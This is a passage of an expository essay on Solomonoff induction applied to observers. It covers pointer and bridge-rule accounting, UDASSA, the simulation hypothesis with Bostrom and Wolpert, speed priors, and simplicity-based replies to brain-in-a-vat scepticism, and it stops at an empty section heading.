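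A 1,300-bit program prints the camera's feed, so the feed isn't a typical string, and its address in the list of numbers has a short description: run the physics, read the camera and use the result as the address. But this description contains the whole 1,300-bit program, so the agent would do better to run that program and discard the list. Without the program, every new percept adds another bit to the address, and the theory never predicts anything. Hutter calls such a theory a "theory of nothing".

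His remedy is to judge theories in pairs. A program q computes a universe, and a program s reads that universe and prints what one observer perceives. Among the pairs that reproduce every percept so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest

length(q) + length(s)

Here q holds the laws and the starting conditions, and s holds the pointer and the bridge rule. If the theory is probabilistic, Hutter adds the number of bits needed to specify the outcomes of chance events. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) adopts the same sum to fix multiverse theories' lack of predictive power, which it calls a fatal flaw. Hutter's rule picks a single best pair, so it is closer to MDL than to Solomonoff's average over all programs.

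The sum also shows when a model should move the observer away from the centre. A model with the Earth at the centre describes the planets much as astronomers see them, so s can be simple. A model with the Sun at the centre needs extra code to convert its orbits into the view from Earth. It is still the better theory by Hutter's rule if its simpler orbits save more bits than the conversion adds. The Earth-centred model also needs extra bits to correct every observation it gets wrong.

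### How long is the pointer?

Hutter roughly estimates that a program for the physics of our universe, meaning the standard model of particle physics plus gravity, would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 characters. At eight bits per character that is 160,000 bits, and he suspects that the shortest version might be a tenth as long. To locate a person in the universe, he numbers all the stars that have ever existed, which takes about 75 bits, and adds 3 bits for the planet and 33 for one human among seven billion. The total is about 111 bits, less than one per cent of even the shorter estimate for the physics.

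These figures leave out the code for recognising a star, a planet and a person, and the code for a person might be long. Hutter's alternative is to give the observer's coordinates in space and time. By a rough calculation, locating a spot in the visible universe to the nearest millimetre takes about 100 bits for each of the three directions, and locating a moment to the nearest millisecond takes about 70. With coordinates, the program doesn't have to define a person. But a camera moves, so the pointer also needs a rule for following it, and the bridge rule still has to specify what to read there.

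Still, the pointer grows slowly as the world gets larger. Doubling the width of the universe in every direction adds only three bits, one per direction. A theory can therefore include an immense universe if the extra size simplifies the laws or the starting conditions even slightly. The sequence of all numbers fails mainly because locating the feed in it takes as many bits as writing the feed down, rather than because the sequence is so large.

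### Computing every universe at once

*A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) describes a short program that computes all computable universes. It lists every possible program and runs the first at every second step, the second at every second remaining step, and so on, so the kth program gets one step in 2^k. Programs far down the list progress slowly, but each gets an unlimited number of steps, so this method, called dovetailing, eventually reaches every moment of every computable universe.

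Schmidhuber argues that computing all universes takes less information than computing just one. If a universe contains truly random events, a program for that universe alone must include the outcome of each event. A program for all universes can leave these outcomes out because it computes every possible one.

However, an agent's percepts come from one camera in one universe, so the agent's program must still select that universe. Suppose the dovetailing code takes 100 bits. The program then needs 1,000 bits to specify which universe to read and 300 to find and read the camera. The pointer to the feed must also encode any random events that affect it. Hutter proves more generally that any theory can be restated inside the all-universes program with only a constant increase in length.

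| Program for the million-bit feed | Rules or laws | What it must add | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the feed | 20 | 1,000,000 (the feed) | 1,000,020 |
| List of patterns | 5,000 | 141,000 (the exceptions) | 146,000 |
| Every string | 50 | 1,000,000 (the address) | 1,000,050 |
| One world | 1,000 | 300 (pointer and bridge rule) | 1,300 |
| Every universe | 100 | 1,300 (which universe, pointer and bridge rule) | 1,400 |

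The program for every universe does far better than the one for every string, because a lawful universe's own program serves as a short address for it. It is also faster, as Schmidhuber shows in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* with the example of a long string of ones. A program that lists all strings in order of length must first list every shorter string, so its running time grows exponentially with the length. Under dovetailing, the program that prints ones gets a fixed share of the steps, so the time grows only in proportion to the length.

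Schmidhuber also asks which universe an observer should expect to be in. He weights each universe that contains the observer by its prior probability. This takes into account the length of the universe's program but not the information needed to find the observer inside it. If a list of every string counted as a universe, it would get a high probability, because its program is very short and it contains every observer. Hutter points out that Schmidhuber left the treatment of observers informal, and adding the length of s prevents this result.

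### What if the program searches for observers?

Instead of specifying our laws, a program might run every possible physics and search the results for an observer. If the search takes few bits to describe, this program could be shorter than one that states our laws. The best explanation of an agent's percepts would then be that the agent is some observer in some world. Critics object that this leaves one Solomonoff induction running inside another, and that the agent learns nothing about physics.

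The program still has to print this camera's feed, though, and it will usually find other observers first, so it must specify how many to skip. Suppose that running everything takes 100 bits, and that a test for observers, including code to read off their percepts, takes 400. If the right observer comes after 2^300 others, specifying how many to skip takes about 300 bits, and the total of 800 is shorter than the 1,300-bit program. If it comes after 2^900 others, the total is 1,400 bits, which is longer. Which program is shorter depends on how rare observers are among simple worlds and on how briefly a program can define them, and nobody knows either.

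A successful search wouldn't necessarily undermine ordinary physics. If the search finds our world, the program computes our laws as a step in producing the feed, so it makes the same predictions as those laws. We would have learned that our physics has a shorter description than its equations. The objection is stronger if the search finds a different world that has produced the same feed so far, because the next percept may differ between the two worlds.

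Hutter's defence of Occam's razor also offers an answer to the complaint about nested inductions. He assumes that all computable universes exist and that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some maximum length. Adding unread bits to the end of a program doesn't change what it computes. If the maximum is 1,020 bits, about two million of these programs therefore compute a universe with a 1,000-bit program, while about two thousand compute one with a 1,010-bit program. We are then about a thousand times as likely to be in the simpler universe, which matches the universal prior. Hutter simplifies the proof by considering observers who see their entire universe, so his proof doesn't settle how much weight a hard-to-find observer should get.

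### UDASSA

Some people use the same accounting to ask which observer they are and at what moment, in a theory called UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"). The universal distribution is Solomonoff's prior, applied to any bit string that describes something. An observer-moment is a stretch of one observer's experience too short for any noticeable change. The theory treats your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, each weighted by about 2^-n, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that locates it.

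The wiki page *UDASSA* traces the idea to Wei Dai, who proposed it on the everything-list mailing list, and reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011. *UD + ASSA* (Finney 2005) is an early statement of the view, in which the universal distribution describes what exists and the self-selection assumption describes, roughly, how we stand in relation to it. *Summary of UDASSA* also credits Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark, and treats conscious beings as information structures. The accounting does not need this much metaphysics, because, as Carlsmith notes, one can apply Solomonoff induction to the question of who one is without holding that only information exists.

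Programs for two observer-moments in the same world use the same bits to describe its laws and starting conditions, so the observer-moments' relative probability depends only on their pointers and bridge rules. If one takes 300 bits to find and read and the other takes 310, the first is 1,024 times as likely to be yours. These unequal weights give UDASSA an advantage in an infinite world, where infinitely many observers can't all have the same positive probability. They may also help with Boltzmann brains, brains that random fluctuations briefly assemble in a very old universe. Boltzmann brains might vastly outnumber ordinary brains, but each might need such a long pointer that their total weight stays small.

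LessWrong's *UDASSA* claims that evidence can favour another rule for assigning probabilities to observers over UDASSA by at most a factor that depends on how complicated the rule is. This resembles the dominance property of the universal prior.

Carlsmith grants several of these advantages but thinks the drawbacks are serious. He imagines a million people with identical experiences in numbered rooms, and a pointer that gives the room number. Each extra symbol divides the weight by three on the machine he uses, and the person in room 1 gets 27 times the weight of the person in room 10, though nothing about the two people explains the difference. Carlsmith says he wouldn't bet on being in a low-numbered room, and someone who repeatedly placed such bets for all the occupants would lose money.

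Defenders can reply that the shortest real pointer wouldn't use door numbers. Carlsmith thinks this makes matters worse, because nobody knows what the pointer would use instead, and the answer depends on the choice of universal machine. He is open to treating Solomonoff induction as an ideal of reasoning but doubts that it helps much in working out who one is. He advises against basing important decisions on UDASSA when they would look bad by ordinary standards.

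Carlsmith also asks why he isn't a quark. A pointer written in the language of physics should be simpler if it picks out a particle rather than a person, and the matching bridge rule would then output that particle's history. This rival hypothesis causes little trouble for an agent predicting its percepts, because a quark's history soon fails to match a camera feed. The puzzle remains for someone who expected the theory to predict what kind of thing they would turn out to be, although he admits that other theories in this area don't explain this either.

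Dai himself later moved away from the view. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), he calls it flawed but a possible stepping stone towards a more general account of rationality. One of his worries was that people might build it into an AI, which could then never come to believe in an uncomputable phenomenon, whatever evidence it saw.

### Is the bridge rule a theory of mind?

The code that computes the world runs the same way whichever camera or brain the program reads, so the code that reads off percepts affects nothing in that world. In 2012, in comments on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Carl Shulman compared this read-off code to mind as epiphenomenalists conceive of it, something that physical events produce but that has no physical effects. He also compared it to the "psychophysical laws" that David Chalmers proposed to connect physical states with experiences.

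Shulman asked what Solomonoff induction would predict if engineers were about to rebuild the camera from different materials that do the same job. Suppose one bridge rule reads charges in silicon and is 200 bits long, while another reads whatever part serves as the light sensor and is 260 bits long. Both fit every percept so far, so the agent favours the silicon rule by 2^60 to one and expects its feed to fail after the rebuilding. If the feed continues as normal, this refutes the silicon rule, and the agent relies on the longer rule from then on.

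A similar comparison underlies a dispute about consciousness. Computationalists hold that a brain's experiences depend only on its computations, so a perfect digital simulation of the brain would have the same experiences. The physicalists in this dispute identify experience with a specific physical phenomenon, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a post from November 2025, reconstructs an argument for physicalism from a talk by the writer cube_flipper.

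One argument for physicalism over computationalism assumes that we should judge theories of consciousness by fit and simplicity, as in Solomonoff induction. The best model of our observations has three parts: a complete physics, a bridge that maps any region of space and time to the experience there, and a pointer to the region that is oneself. A physicalist bridge only has to pick out a pattern in a field. A computationalist bridge has to do something similar and then interpret that pattern as a computation, perhaps through several layers, such as logic gates, machine code and a programming language. Each layer makes the bridge longer. If both bridges fit the evidence equally well, and if our theory of consciousness should be the bridge we use to predict our own experience, then we should prefer physicalism.

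The post itself questions this conclusion, mainly by challenging the claim that computationalist bridges must be longer. A simple, general definition of when a physical system carries out a computation would remove most of the extra length. The post acknowledges that nobody has found such a definition, and that if one exists it might be uncomputable, in which case no finite bridge rule could use it.

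One commenter on the post imagined a person whose brain keeps moving to new materials while running the same computation. A physicalist bridge would need a new clause for each material, whereas a computationalist bridge would stay the same. This resembles the case of the rebuilt camera, but it's harder to test. We can check whether a camera's feed continues, but if the person reports that their experience hasn't changed, a physicalist can maintain that they are mistaken. Cube_flipper expects that experience would change if someone altered the brain's field without altering its computation, while the post predicts that it wouldn't. No one has the technology to test this.

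Another commenter argued that the rival theories make identical predictions, so predictive success can't decide between them. The choice then rests on simplicity alone, and which theory is simpler depends on the universal machine. A machine with a built-in test for whether a system carries out a computation could make the computationalist bridge the shorter one.

A program that predicts percepts needs a bridge rule even if experience follows necessarily from the physical facts. A further reply holds that the program shouldn't have to specify a bridge in that case. This may be right about experience, but even if the charges on a sensor fully determine what a camera records, the program still needs instructions to find those charges and print them as bits.

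## When would such an agent conclude that it lives in a simulation?

The world that an agent sees through its camera might be running on a computer in a larger world, called the host world. One program can print the agent's percepts by computing the agent's world directly. Another can compute the host world, find the right computer in it and read the percepts out of that computer's memory. Solomonoff induction weighs these two programs, like any others, by their length.

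### Counting the bits

The direct program from the previous section uses 1,000 bits for the laws and starting conditions of the agent's world and 300 for the pointer and bridge rule, for a total of 1,300. The simulation program computes the host world instead. Its pointer must find the computer in the host world, decode the computer's memory into a simulated world, and then find the camera in that simulated world. The last step takes the same 300 bits as before.

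Suppose, with invented figures, that the host world's laws and starting conditions take 400 bits, finding and decoding the simulation takes 700, and the rest of the pointer takes 300. Together they make a program of 1,400 bits. A direct program of 1,300 bits then has 2^100 times its weight. If finding and decoding takes only 550 bits, the simulation program shrinks to 1,250 bits, and the agent favours the simulation by a factor of 2^50, or about a thousand trillion to one.

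Both programs include the same 300 bits for finding the camera, so those bits don't affect which program is shorter. The simulation program is shorter only if describing the host world and finding the simulation within it takes fewer than the 1,000 bits needed to describe the agent's own laws and starting conditions.

A host world doesn't achieve this just by being simple and large. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few short rules, and it can run any program. If a short rule fills an endless grid with random-looking cells, every finite pattern should turn up somewhere, including a computer running our physics. But, as with Hutter's list of all the numbers, the address uses as many bits as it saves. A pattern containing 1,000 particular bits turns up by chance only about once in 2^1000 places, so its address takes about 1,000 bits.

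The pointer gets shorter only if something in the host world makes simulations like ours more common than they would be by chance. Inhabitants who build computers could do this if they like to simulate worlds with simple laws or with life in them, perhaps for their own purposes. Nobody knows how many bits this would save. The agent's conclusion also depends on the choice of universal machine, since one that shortens the description of our physics by 60 bits relative to the host world's would reverse the 2^50 result.

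### Why ordinary percepts can't settle it

If the direct program and the simulation program print the same stream forever, no percept can change the odds between them. An agent that starts with odds of 2^50 to 1 in favour of the simulation still has those odds after a billion frames. An agent in an unsimulated world would be just as sure that it was simulated, and it would never make a wrong prediction because of this belief.

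Wolpert (2024) argues in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* that if a Turing machine can compute everything we can measure, no experiment can rule out that our measurements are the output of a program running on such a machine.

### Glitches and interventions

Percepts can change the odds if the two programs need different numbers of bits to account for them. Suppose everything the camera sees freezes for an instant and then jumps ahead. The direct program needs 15 bits to specify when this happens and 45 for an exception to its physics, or 60 in total. The simulation program also needs 15 bits for the moment, but it already contains a computer that could stall, so five more bits can specify the fault, for a total of 20. The glitch shifts the odds towards the simulation by a factor of 2^40.

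| Glitches so far | Direct program (bits) | Simulation program (bits) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 | 1,400 | 2^100 for direct |
| 1 | 1,360 | 1,420 | 2^60 for direct |
| 2 | 1,420 | 1,440 | 2^20 for direct |
| 3 | 1,480 | 1,460 | 2^20 for simulation |

The table assumes that each glitch is a separate surprise. If the world froze every thousand seconds, the direct program could contain that rule once, and the agent would treat the freezes as an odd law of nature. The direct program may also have a shorter way to explain a glitch than an exception to physics. Describing a loose cable in the camera might take 21 bits, including the 15 that specify when the glitch happens, and then the glitch would shift the odds by only a factor of two. An event is good evidence for a host world only if it is hard to explain by anything in the agent's own world.

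Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) describes such an event. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256. As seen from Earth, one star changes every 1,005 milliseconds, even though the stars are at very different distances and their light must have left them at very different times. The flickering stops after about four million changes and resumes ten years later with a second message of the same kind.

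The people in the story read the bright and dim stars as bits, arrange them in a grid, and find that the grid looks like a projection of objects in a world with five spatial dimensions. They work out equations for how these objects move, and by the fifth message the next grid looks almost exactly as they expect. A program that listed the bits would grow with every message, whereas a program that computes the five-dimensional world hardly grows once it has the right laws. The characters become reasonably certain that their universe runs on a computer in that world.

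The bits in the messages show only that another world exists and can affect the stars. The characters infer that this world also runs their universe from its inhabitants' power over the stars and from a physics that seems to allow enormously powerful computers. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that anyone will ever see such messages, but it shows how percepts could favour a host world by millions of bits.

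### How much could three frames reveal?

Yudkowsky concludes that people use only a tiny part of the information in their percepts. He claims that a superintelligence attached to a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. It might even guess the theory from one frame showing a bent blade of grass. In theory, he says, each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability.

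Such an agent could receive enough bits. Three frames from the webcam in the first section contain about 200 million, while Hutter roughly estimated that a program of our physics would take 160,000. But bits help only if the hypotheses predict different values for them. The computational physicist who writes as titotal notes that a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on reveals hardly more than one from a toy camera, and that the 21st frame of a fall adds little to the first 20.

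Titotal mainly objects that the frames don't contain the evidence that led physicists to these theories. Two falling apples accelerate in the same direction and show no sign of attracting each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the gravitational force between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times as hard. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the agent would have to assume an unseen mass about 25 orders of magnitude greater than anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that objects accelerate downwards, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. The evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory is subtler still and came from precise astronomical measurements.

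*[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later repost, makes a milder claim in its summary, that a large team could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. Even this is doubtful if the apple's positions are the only evidence. Two positions are consistent with constant speed, and any three fit some constant acceleration, so testing the law takes at least four frames.

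The best defence of Yudkowsky is that an ideal agent has to explain everything in the frames, including the apple's colour, the shadows and the shape of the grass, not just the apple's path. Suppose an ordinary compressed version of the three frames takes ten million bits, of which nine million are sensor noise that any program must include. A program that computes a universe is then shorter if its laws, its pointer and its record of the chance events behind this scene take fewer than the remaining million bits.

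Nobody has a good estimate of that total, so the claim remains open for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory some weight before the first frame, so it is trivial that general relativity is under consideration. The claim is interesting only if three frames would give general relativity a substantial share of the weight, and titotal's objections are strong reasons to doubt this for any reasoner that can't search through whole universes.

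### An agent in a small game world

Titotal illustrated the argument with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. The code that generated them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so an agent that concluded that either theory governed the pictured world would have been wrong.

Suppose an agent's whole world is a small computer game on a grid. A program that computes the game directly needs 500 bits for the rules, 200 for the map, and 50 for the pointer and bridge rule, or 750 in total. A program that computes our universe first needs 1,000 bits for our universe, perhaps 400 to find the computer running the game and decode it, and the same last 50, or 1,450 in total. The agent will learn the rules and predict the game perfectly, but it will give the true explanation, that a computer in our universe is running the game, 2^700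 times less weight than the direct program.

Signs of digital machinery do little to show the agent that it lives in a simulation. If the score returns to zero after 65,535, a human player would suspect a 16-bit counter. For the agent, this is one more rule of the game, and "the score wraps round at 2^16" takes only a few bits to write.

Now suppose the designers of a richer game add painted landscapes, a long map and pages of dialogue in English, and that this material takes 50,000 bits even when compressed. The direct program has to include all of it, because the rules of the game don't explain it, and grows to 50,750 bits. In our universe the material has causes, because people with a language and a history made it. If the chance events that shaped their choices take 20,000 bits to specify, the program that computes our universe is 21,450 bits long, and the agent should conclude that its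 world has designers. If those chance events take more than 49,300 bits, the direct program is still shorter.

The same reasoning applies to titotal's pictures. Artists who had seen real apples made them, so a program that computes our universe might still be a short explanation of the pictures, even though the graphics code contains no gravity.

Titotal also argues that an agent that may be in a simulation has more reason to prefer simple laws, because simulators wouldn't waste time and energy programming general relativity into a scene with one apple. This is a reasonable guess about simulators, but Titotal mixes up computing time with program length. General relativity is slow to compute, but its equations are short, and Solomonoff induction weights programs only by their length.

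### Why a thousand copies need not count a thousand times

Suppose the host world runs 1,024 identical copies of the simulation instead of one. It seems that the agent should now be 1,024 times as likely to be simulated. But each program prints a single feed, so it has to read one particular copy. If it first finds the group of computers and then picks one by number, the number takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. There are now 1,024 programs of 1,260 bits each in place of one program of 1,250, and their total weight is

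1,024 × 2^-1260 = 2^-1250

which is what the single copy had. In general, n copies cost about log₂ n bits each to tell apart, which divides each one's weight by n, and adding up n of them restores the original total.

This cancellation fails if the program can reach a copy without finding the group first. Suppose it takes 550 bits to locate a lone simulation by a description such as "the largest computer", and 560 bits to locate it by its coordinates in the host world. With one copy, the coordinates add less than a thousandth to the total weight. If there are 1,024 scattered copies, each has its own 560-bit coordinates, and together these weigh as much as the route through the group, which doubles the total. With 2^20 copies, the coordinates outweigh the group route by 1,024 to 1, and after that, doubling the number of copies nearly doubles the weight. The weight can't keep growing forever,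 because no valid program is the beginning of another, which means that all the pointers into one host world together can never weigh more than the program for that world.

The weights of copies in different host worlds also add up. If 1,024 different host worlds each yield a 1,250-bit program for the agent's percepts, the total weight is 2^-1240. This total is limited too, because Schmidhuber cites a theorem that all the programs for a given string together outweigh the shortest one by at most a constant factor. So if an enormous number of long programs print the same string, a much shorter program must also print it.

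How the weight is divided matters once the copies see different things. Suppose engineers are about to duplicate a camera together with the agent's memory, then carry the original and the duplicate to different rooms. A program that prints one feed must specify which camera to follow. If "follow the original" and "follow the duplicate" take one bit each, the agent expects each room with probability 1/2. After the move, each agent sees which room it is in and discards the programs that follow the other camera.

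Now suppose there are 1,000 copies of the agent, one of which will stand beside a tower. Specifying a copy by number takes about 10 bits, but specifying "the one beside the tower" might take only 3 bits. The agent then assigns a probability of about 11 per cent to seeing the tower, although only one copy in a thousand will see it.

### Bostrom counts people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument gives equal weight to every observer with experiences like ours, simulated or not. Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run realistic simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that could run them do so, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. If the third claim is true, he concluded, we are almost certainly simulated.

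The argument leaves open which claim holds. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) combines the first two into a single "physical hypothesis", since in both cases nobody simulates conscious beings, and compares it with the hypothesis that some civilisations do. If someone gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2, and simulations would create a thousand simulated people for every real one, the probability of being simulated is 1/2 × 1,000/1,001, or just under a half. (Some people would also raise the probability of a hypothesis because it contains more observers, and this calculation does not.)

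Gabriel Leuenberger challenges the head-count itself in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*. In the case Bostrom describes, the simulators live in the same universe as the real people, so, as in UDASSA, only the cost of finding and reading each mind matters. If there are S simulated and R real mind-states (snapshots of a mind at one moment), and s and r are the average weights of the pointers that extract them, then

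P(simulated) ≈ S·s / (S·s + R·r)

Bostrom's count is the special case where s equals r. Suppose there are a thousand simulated mind-states for each real one. If reading a simulated mind out of a computer takes 20 more bits than reading a real one out of a brain, s is about a millionth of r, and the probability of being simulated falls to about 0.1 per cent. If it takes 20 fewer bits, the probability is about one billionth short of 1.

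Leuenberger concludes that Bostrom's three claims don't exhaust the possibilities, because simulated people could be very numerous and still have little weight. If making n times as many simulations adds log₂ n bits to each pointer, s falls by a factor of n, which cancels the increase in S, as described above, and leaves S·s the same.

This is an alternative to the head-count, but it doesn't show that we are unsimulated, because nobody can calculate s or r. Someone who accepts Bostrom's principle can also ask, as with the million people in numbered rooms, why being easy to describe should make a person more likely to be me.

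Leuenberger also rejects Özkural's calculation, which put the probability of the simulation hypothesis at 2^-99000 because of the complexity of the agent needed to create the simulation. Such a figure is wrong because a program doesn't need extra bits to specify the simulators if the host world's laws produce them.

### Charging for nested worlds

Solomonoff induction ignores how long a program runs, so it penalises a simulation inside a simulation only for the extra length of its program. Schmidhuber imagined a Great Programmer who runs every computable universe on a big computer. Some of those universes contain another Great Programmer doing the same, which leads to endless chains of simulations. The inhabitants can't notice how many steps the computer takes to produce each moment, because they live by local time.

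A speed prior gives less weight to programs that run slowly. The simulation program has to compute the host world, including everything outside the simulating computer, and each moment of the simulated world may take many moments of host time. Suppose the 1,250-bit simulation program takes 2^80 times as many steps as the 1,300-bit direct program. In the variant by Filan and colleagues, which divides each program's weight by its running time, the simulation's advantage of 2^50 becomes a disadvantage of 2^30. Schmidhuber's original version in effect doubles every length, so the 50-bit difference counts as 100 bits and the simulation keeps an advantage of 2^20. A speed prior therefore always lowers the relative weight of slow nested worlds, but not always by enough to favor the direct program.

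If each further level slows the computation by another factor of 2^80, three levels add a 240-bit penalty for running time alone. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) reaches a related conclusion without any prior over programs. Each simulation takes its computing resources from the level above, so if every level uses all the power it has, deeper worlds must be simpler or contain less. This argument assumes that computing power is limited, but Schmidhuber's Great Programmer has no such limit.

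Penalising running time also affects worlds that aren't nested. Computing every particle in a galaxy takes far more steps than computing one room with an image of stars in its window. If the shortcut needs 100 extra bits but cuts the running time by a factor of 2^150, the variant by Filan and colleagues favours the room by a factor of 2^50. The penalty would make the agent less inclined to believe in a host world, but more inclined to believe in the kind of efficient world that simulators might build. Leuenberger expects simulators to use efficient approximations, because even an advanced civilisation couldn't recompute every physical event in its past.

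### Could a universe simulate itself?

Wolpert asks what computer science can prove about simulation without assuming anything about our laws of physics. He divides a universe into a computer and everything else. In his definition, one universe can simulate a second if, for any starting state of the second and any later time, the first has a starting state from which its computer eventually stops with an exact description of the second's state at that time.

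His first result assumes that a Turing machine can compute how the simulated universe develops, and that the host universe contains a computer that can run every program. If both assumptions hold, the host can simulate the other universe.

Wolpert then proves that a universe satisfying both assumptions can simulate itself, including the computer that does the simulating. The proof relies on Kleene's second recursion theorem, by which, roughly, one can always write a program that uses its own complete text. The computer can therefore work out its own later states from the program it is running. It doesn't have to start with a complete record of the universe, which would include the computer's memory, which would include the record, and so on without end. The simulation does fall behind the universe as it runs.

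A person in such a universe would also exist in the simulation, in the simulation's simulation, and so on. Wolpert holds that all of them are equally that person and that it is meaningless to ask which one is real. Solomonoff induction gives them different weights, even though their percepts are identical. If each level takes 200 more bits to find, the outermost person has 2^200 times the weight of the person one level in.

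Wolpert also considers simulators who run a universe in encrypted form and then lose the key, so they can no longer read anything in it. For Solomonoff induction, encryption makes the pointer longer, by at most about 256 bits for a 256-bit key, and by less if the program can find where someone wrote down the key in the host world's history.

None of this makes it likely that we live in a simulation. Wolpert does not claim that our universe satisfies either assumption, and he sets aside whether our physics permits the necessary computer, whose memory must be able to grow without limit. He proves what is mathematically possible without assigning probabilities. He also criticises philosophers who assume that all the universes under discussion are equally probable, which is impossible because there are infinitely many. The universal prior avoids this problem by giving them unequal weights. The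 criticism applies less to Bostrom's head-count, because it can compare finite numbers of people within a single history.

Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem to show that no general method can answer many questions about which universes simulate which. An agent that somehow had the shortest program for its percepts would face a similar difficulty. In general, deciding whether the world a program computes will ever contain a computer running another world is as hard as deciding whether a program will ever stop.

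## Does simplicity answer the sceptic who says all experience might be deception?

The idea that a simulation lies behind our percepts is a recent form of an old philosophical problem. Descartes imagined an evil demon who gave him all his experiences. Philosophers now usually imagine a brain in a vat that scientists stimulate with a supercomputer to give it the experiences of an ordinary life. The sceptic claims only that we have no good reason to reject the possibility that we are such brains, because the scientists could have arranged anything we experience. If the sceptic is right, our beliefs about tables and trees are unjustified.

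One common reply is that a real world explains our experience more simply than deception does. Bertrand Russell grants that all of life might be a dream, but calls this "a less simple hypothesis" than the view that objects exist independently of us and cause our sensations (quoted in Beebe 2017, *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?*). Philosophers call this kind of reply abductivism, after abduction, or inference to the best explanation.

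### A ball and its imitation

A crude deception, in which a demon chooses each experience separately, doesn't explain why someone who sees a ball also feels one. A careful sceptic therefore proposes a deception that mirrors the real world in every detail, with a record in a supercomputer for each ordinary object. Vogel (1990) argues in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation* that this is still a worse explanation than the real world, because the deception needs extra machinery to imitate facts, such as shape and location, that the real world supplies by itself.

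A wooden ball on a table has a round outline from every side and fits a round hole whichever way one turns it. If the ball is real, its spherical shape explains both facts, because they follow from the geometry of a sphere. In the supercomputer, the ball is a record that holds a position and a radius. The record isn't round, so the programmers must add one rule to compute a round outline for each viewpoint and another to determine which holes the ball fits.

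Location works similarly. Two real balls can't be in the same place at once, but two records can contain the same position, so the computer needs a rule to keep them different. This example is less convincing than the one about shape, since physicists explain the solidity of wood by the behaviour of electrons and not by geometry alone.

Matthew Gifford (2013) objects in *Skepticism and Elegance* that Vogel ignores the difference between having a property and appearing to have it. We have to explain why the ball looks round, and its being round doesn't guarantee that it will. Light has to travel from the ball to an eye, and a distorting lens might make the ball look like an egg. Someone who believes in the real ball therefore needs laws about light and vision as well as geometry, while the supercomputer could send the appearance of roundness straight to the brain.

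A defender of Vogel can reply that if a deception mirrors everything, it must also imitate the light, the lens and the eye. Both explanations then contain the laws of optics, and the rules for shape still count against the computer explanation. A sceptic could leave out the optics to have fewer laws, but the computer would then need some other way to produce every view correctly, including the view through the lens, and a list of appearances would be far longer than the laws it replaced.

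Gifford also argues that if Vogel's strategy worked, it would remove doubts that ought to remain. Suppose a woman learns that a nearby laboratory has secretly put half of her town's residents into vats. The real-world hypothesis is as simple as it was before, yet she now has good reason to worry that she is in a vat. This is a problem only for those who think simplicity settles the matter. If simplicity is one factor in a probability, strong enough evidence about the laboratory can outweigh it, even if simplicity favours the real-world hypothesis by a thousand to one.

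Solomonoff induction supports Vogel less than one might expect. A universal Turing machine has no built-in geometry, so a program that computes a real ball must also store a position and a radius and compute the outlines. Vogel's comparison doesn't count this geometry as added complexity for the real ball, but it takes up bits in both programs. If the deception needs a longer program, the extra length comes from describing the host world and finding the computer in it.

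### What would a brain in a vat experience?

Huemer (2016) gives a different argument in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*. He thinks the vat and real-world hypotheses are about equally simple, and he bases his objection to the vat hypothesis on likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence.

Huemer starts with a broad version of the vat hypothesis, which says only that scientists are giving a brain some experiences or other. The computer could produce any sequence of experiences, and almost all possible sequences are noise. To illustrate this, he generated 200 images by having a program choose a random colour, out of about 16.7 million, for each pixel in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. All the images looked like the same static.

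Very few such images are ordered. Each is 24 million bits long, and programs half that length can print no more than about one in 2^12,000,000 of them. If the broad vat hypothesis makes all sequences of experiences equally likely, it resembles the fair coin in the first section, which is short to describe but loses half its weight with every bit observed.

The sceptic can object that scientists stimulating a brain in a vat would choose its experiences for a reason. Huemer agrees that it is better to spread the probability evenly over the possible scientists and their equipment, because these explain the experiences. But he argues that few of these possibilities would give the brain the experiences of a normal life. The scientists might prefer to produce pleasure, comedy or the sensation of purple. Even if they wanted to simulate a normal life, their computer might stall whenever the brain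 looked somewhere new, and they would have to write an enormously complicated program with no noticeable bugs.

Huemer doesn't put a number on this. Suppose one team in a thousand wants to simulate an ordinary life, one in a hundred has a good enough computer, and one in ten has the programming skill. If these factors are independent, the likelihood is one in a million. But they may not be, since anyone who can keep a brain alive in a vat and connect it to a computer is probably good at programming too. The one-in-a-thousand figure is also open to dispute, because ordinary lives could be a common choice if advanced civilisations like to simulate their ancestors, as Bostrom's argument supposes they might.

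The sceptic can also point out that the real-world hypothesis doesn't predict anyone's exact experiences, since a creature with reliable senses might have been an octopus or lived on Mars. Huemer accepts this and compares the hypotheses only on broad features of experience, such as lasting objects and the absence of glitches. A real world could be chaotic too, so he lets both hypotheses assume lasting objects that obey laws. The vat hypothesis already needs such objects, namely a vat and a computer. But these objects make orderly experience likely only for someone who perceives them, and a brain in a vat doesn't perceive the vat.

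Huemer finds the same weakness in an imaginary rival to Newton's theory of gravity, in which God moves the planets and happens to choose the ellipses that astronomers observe. The rival theory would have fitted any other motion just as well, even ellipses until 1 January 1787 and something else afterwards. Newton's theory ruled out most of the ways the planets might have moved, so it gained support when they moved as it predicted.

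### Can the sceptic build in the right predictions?

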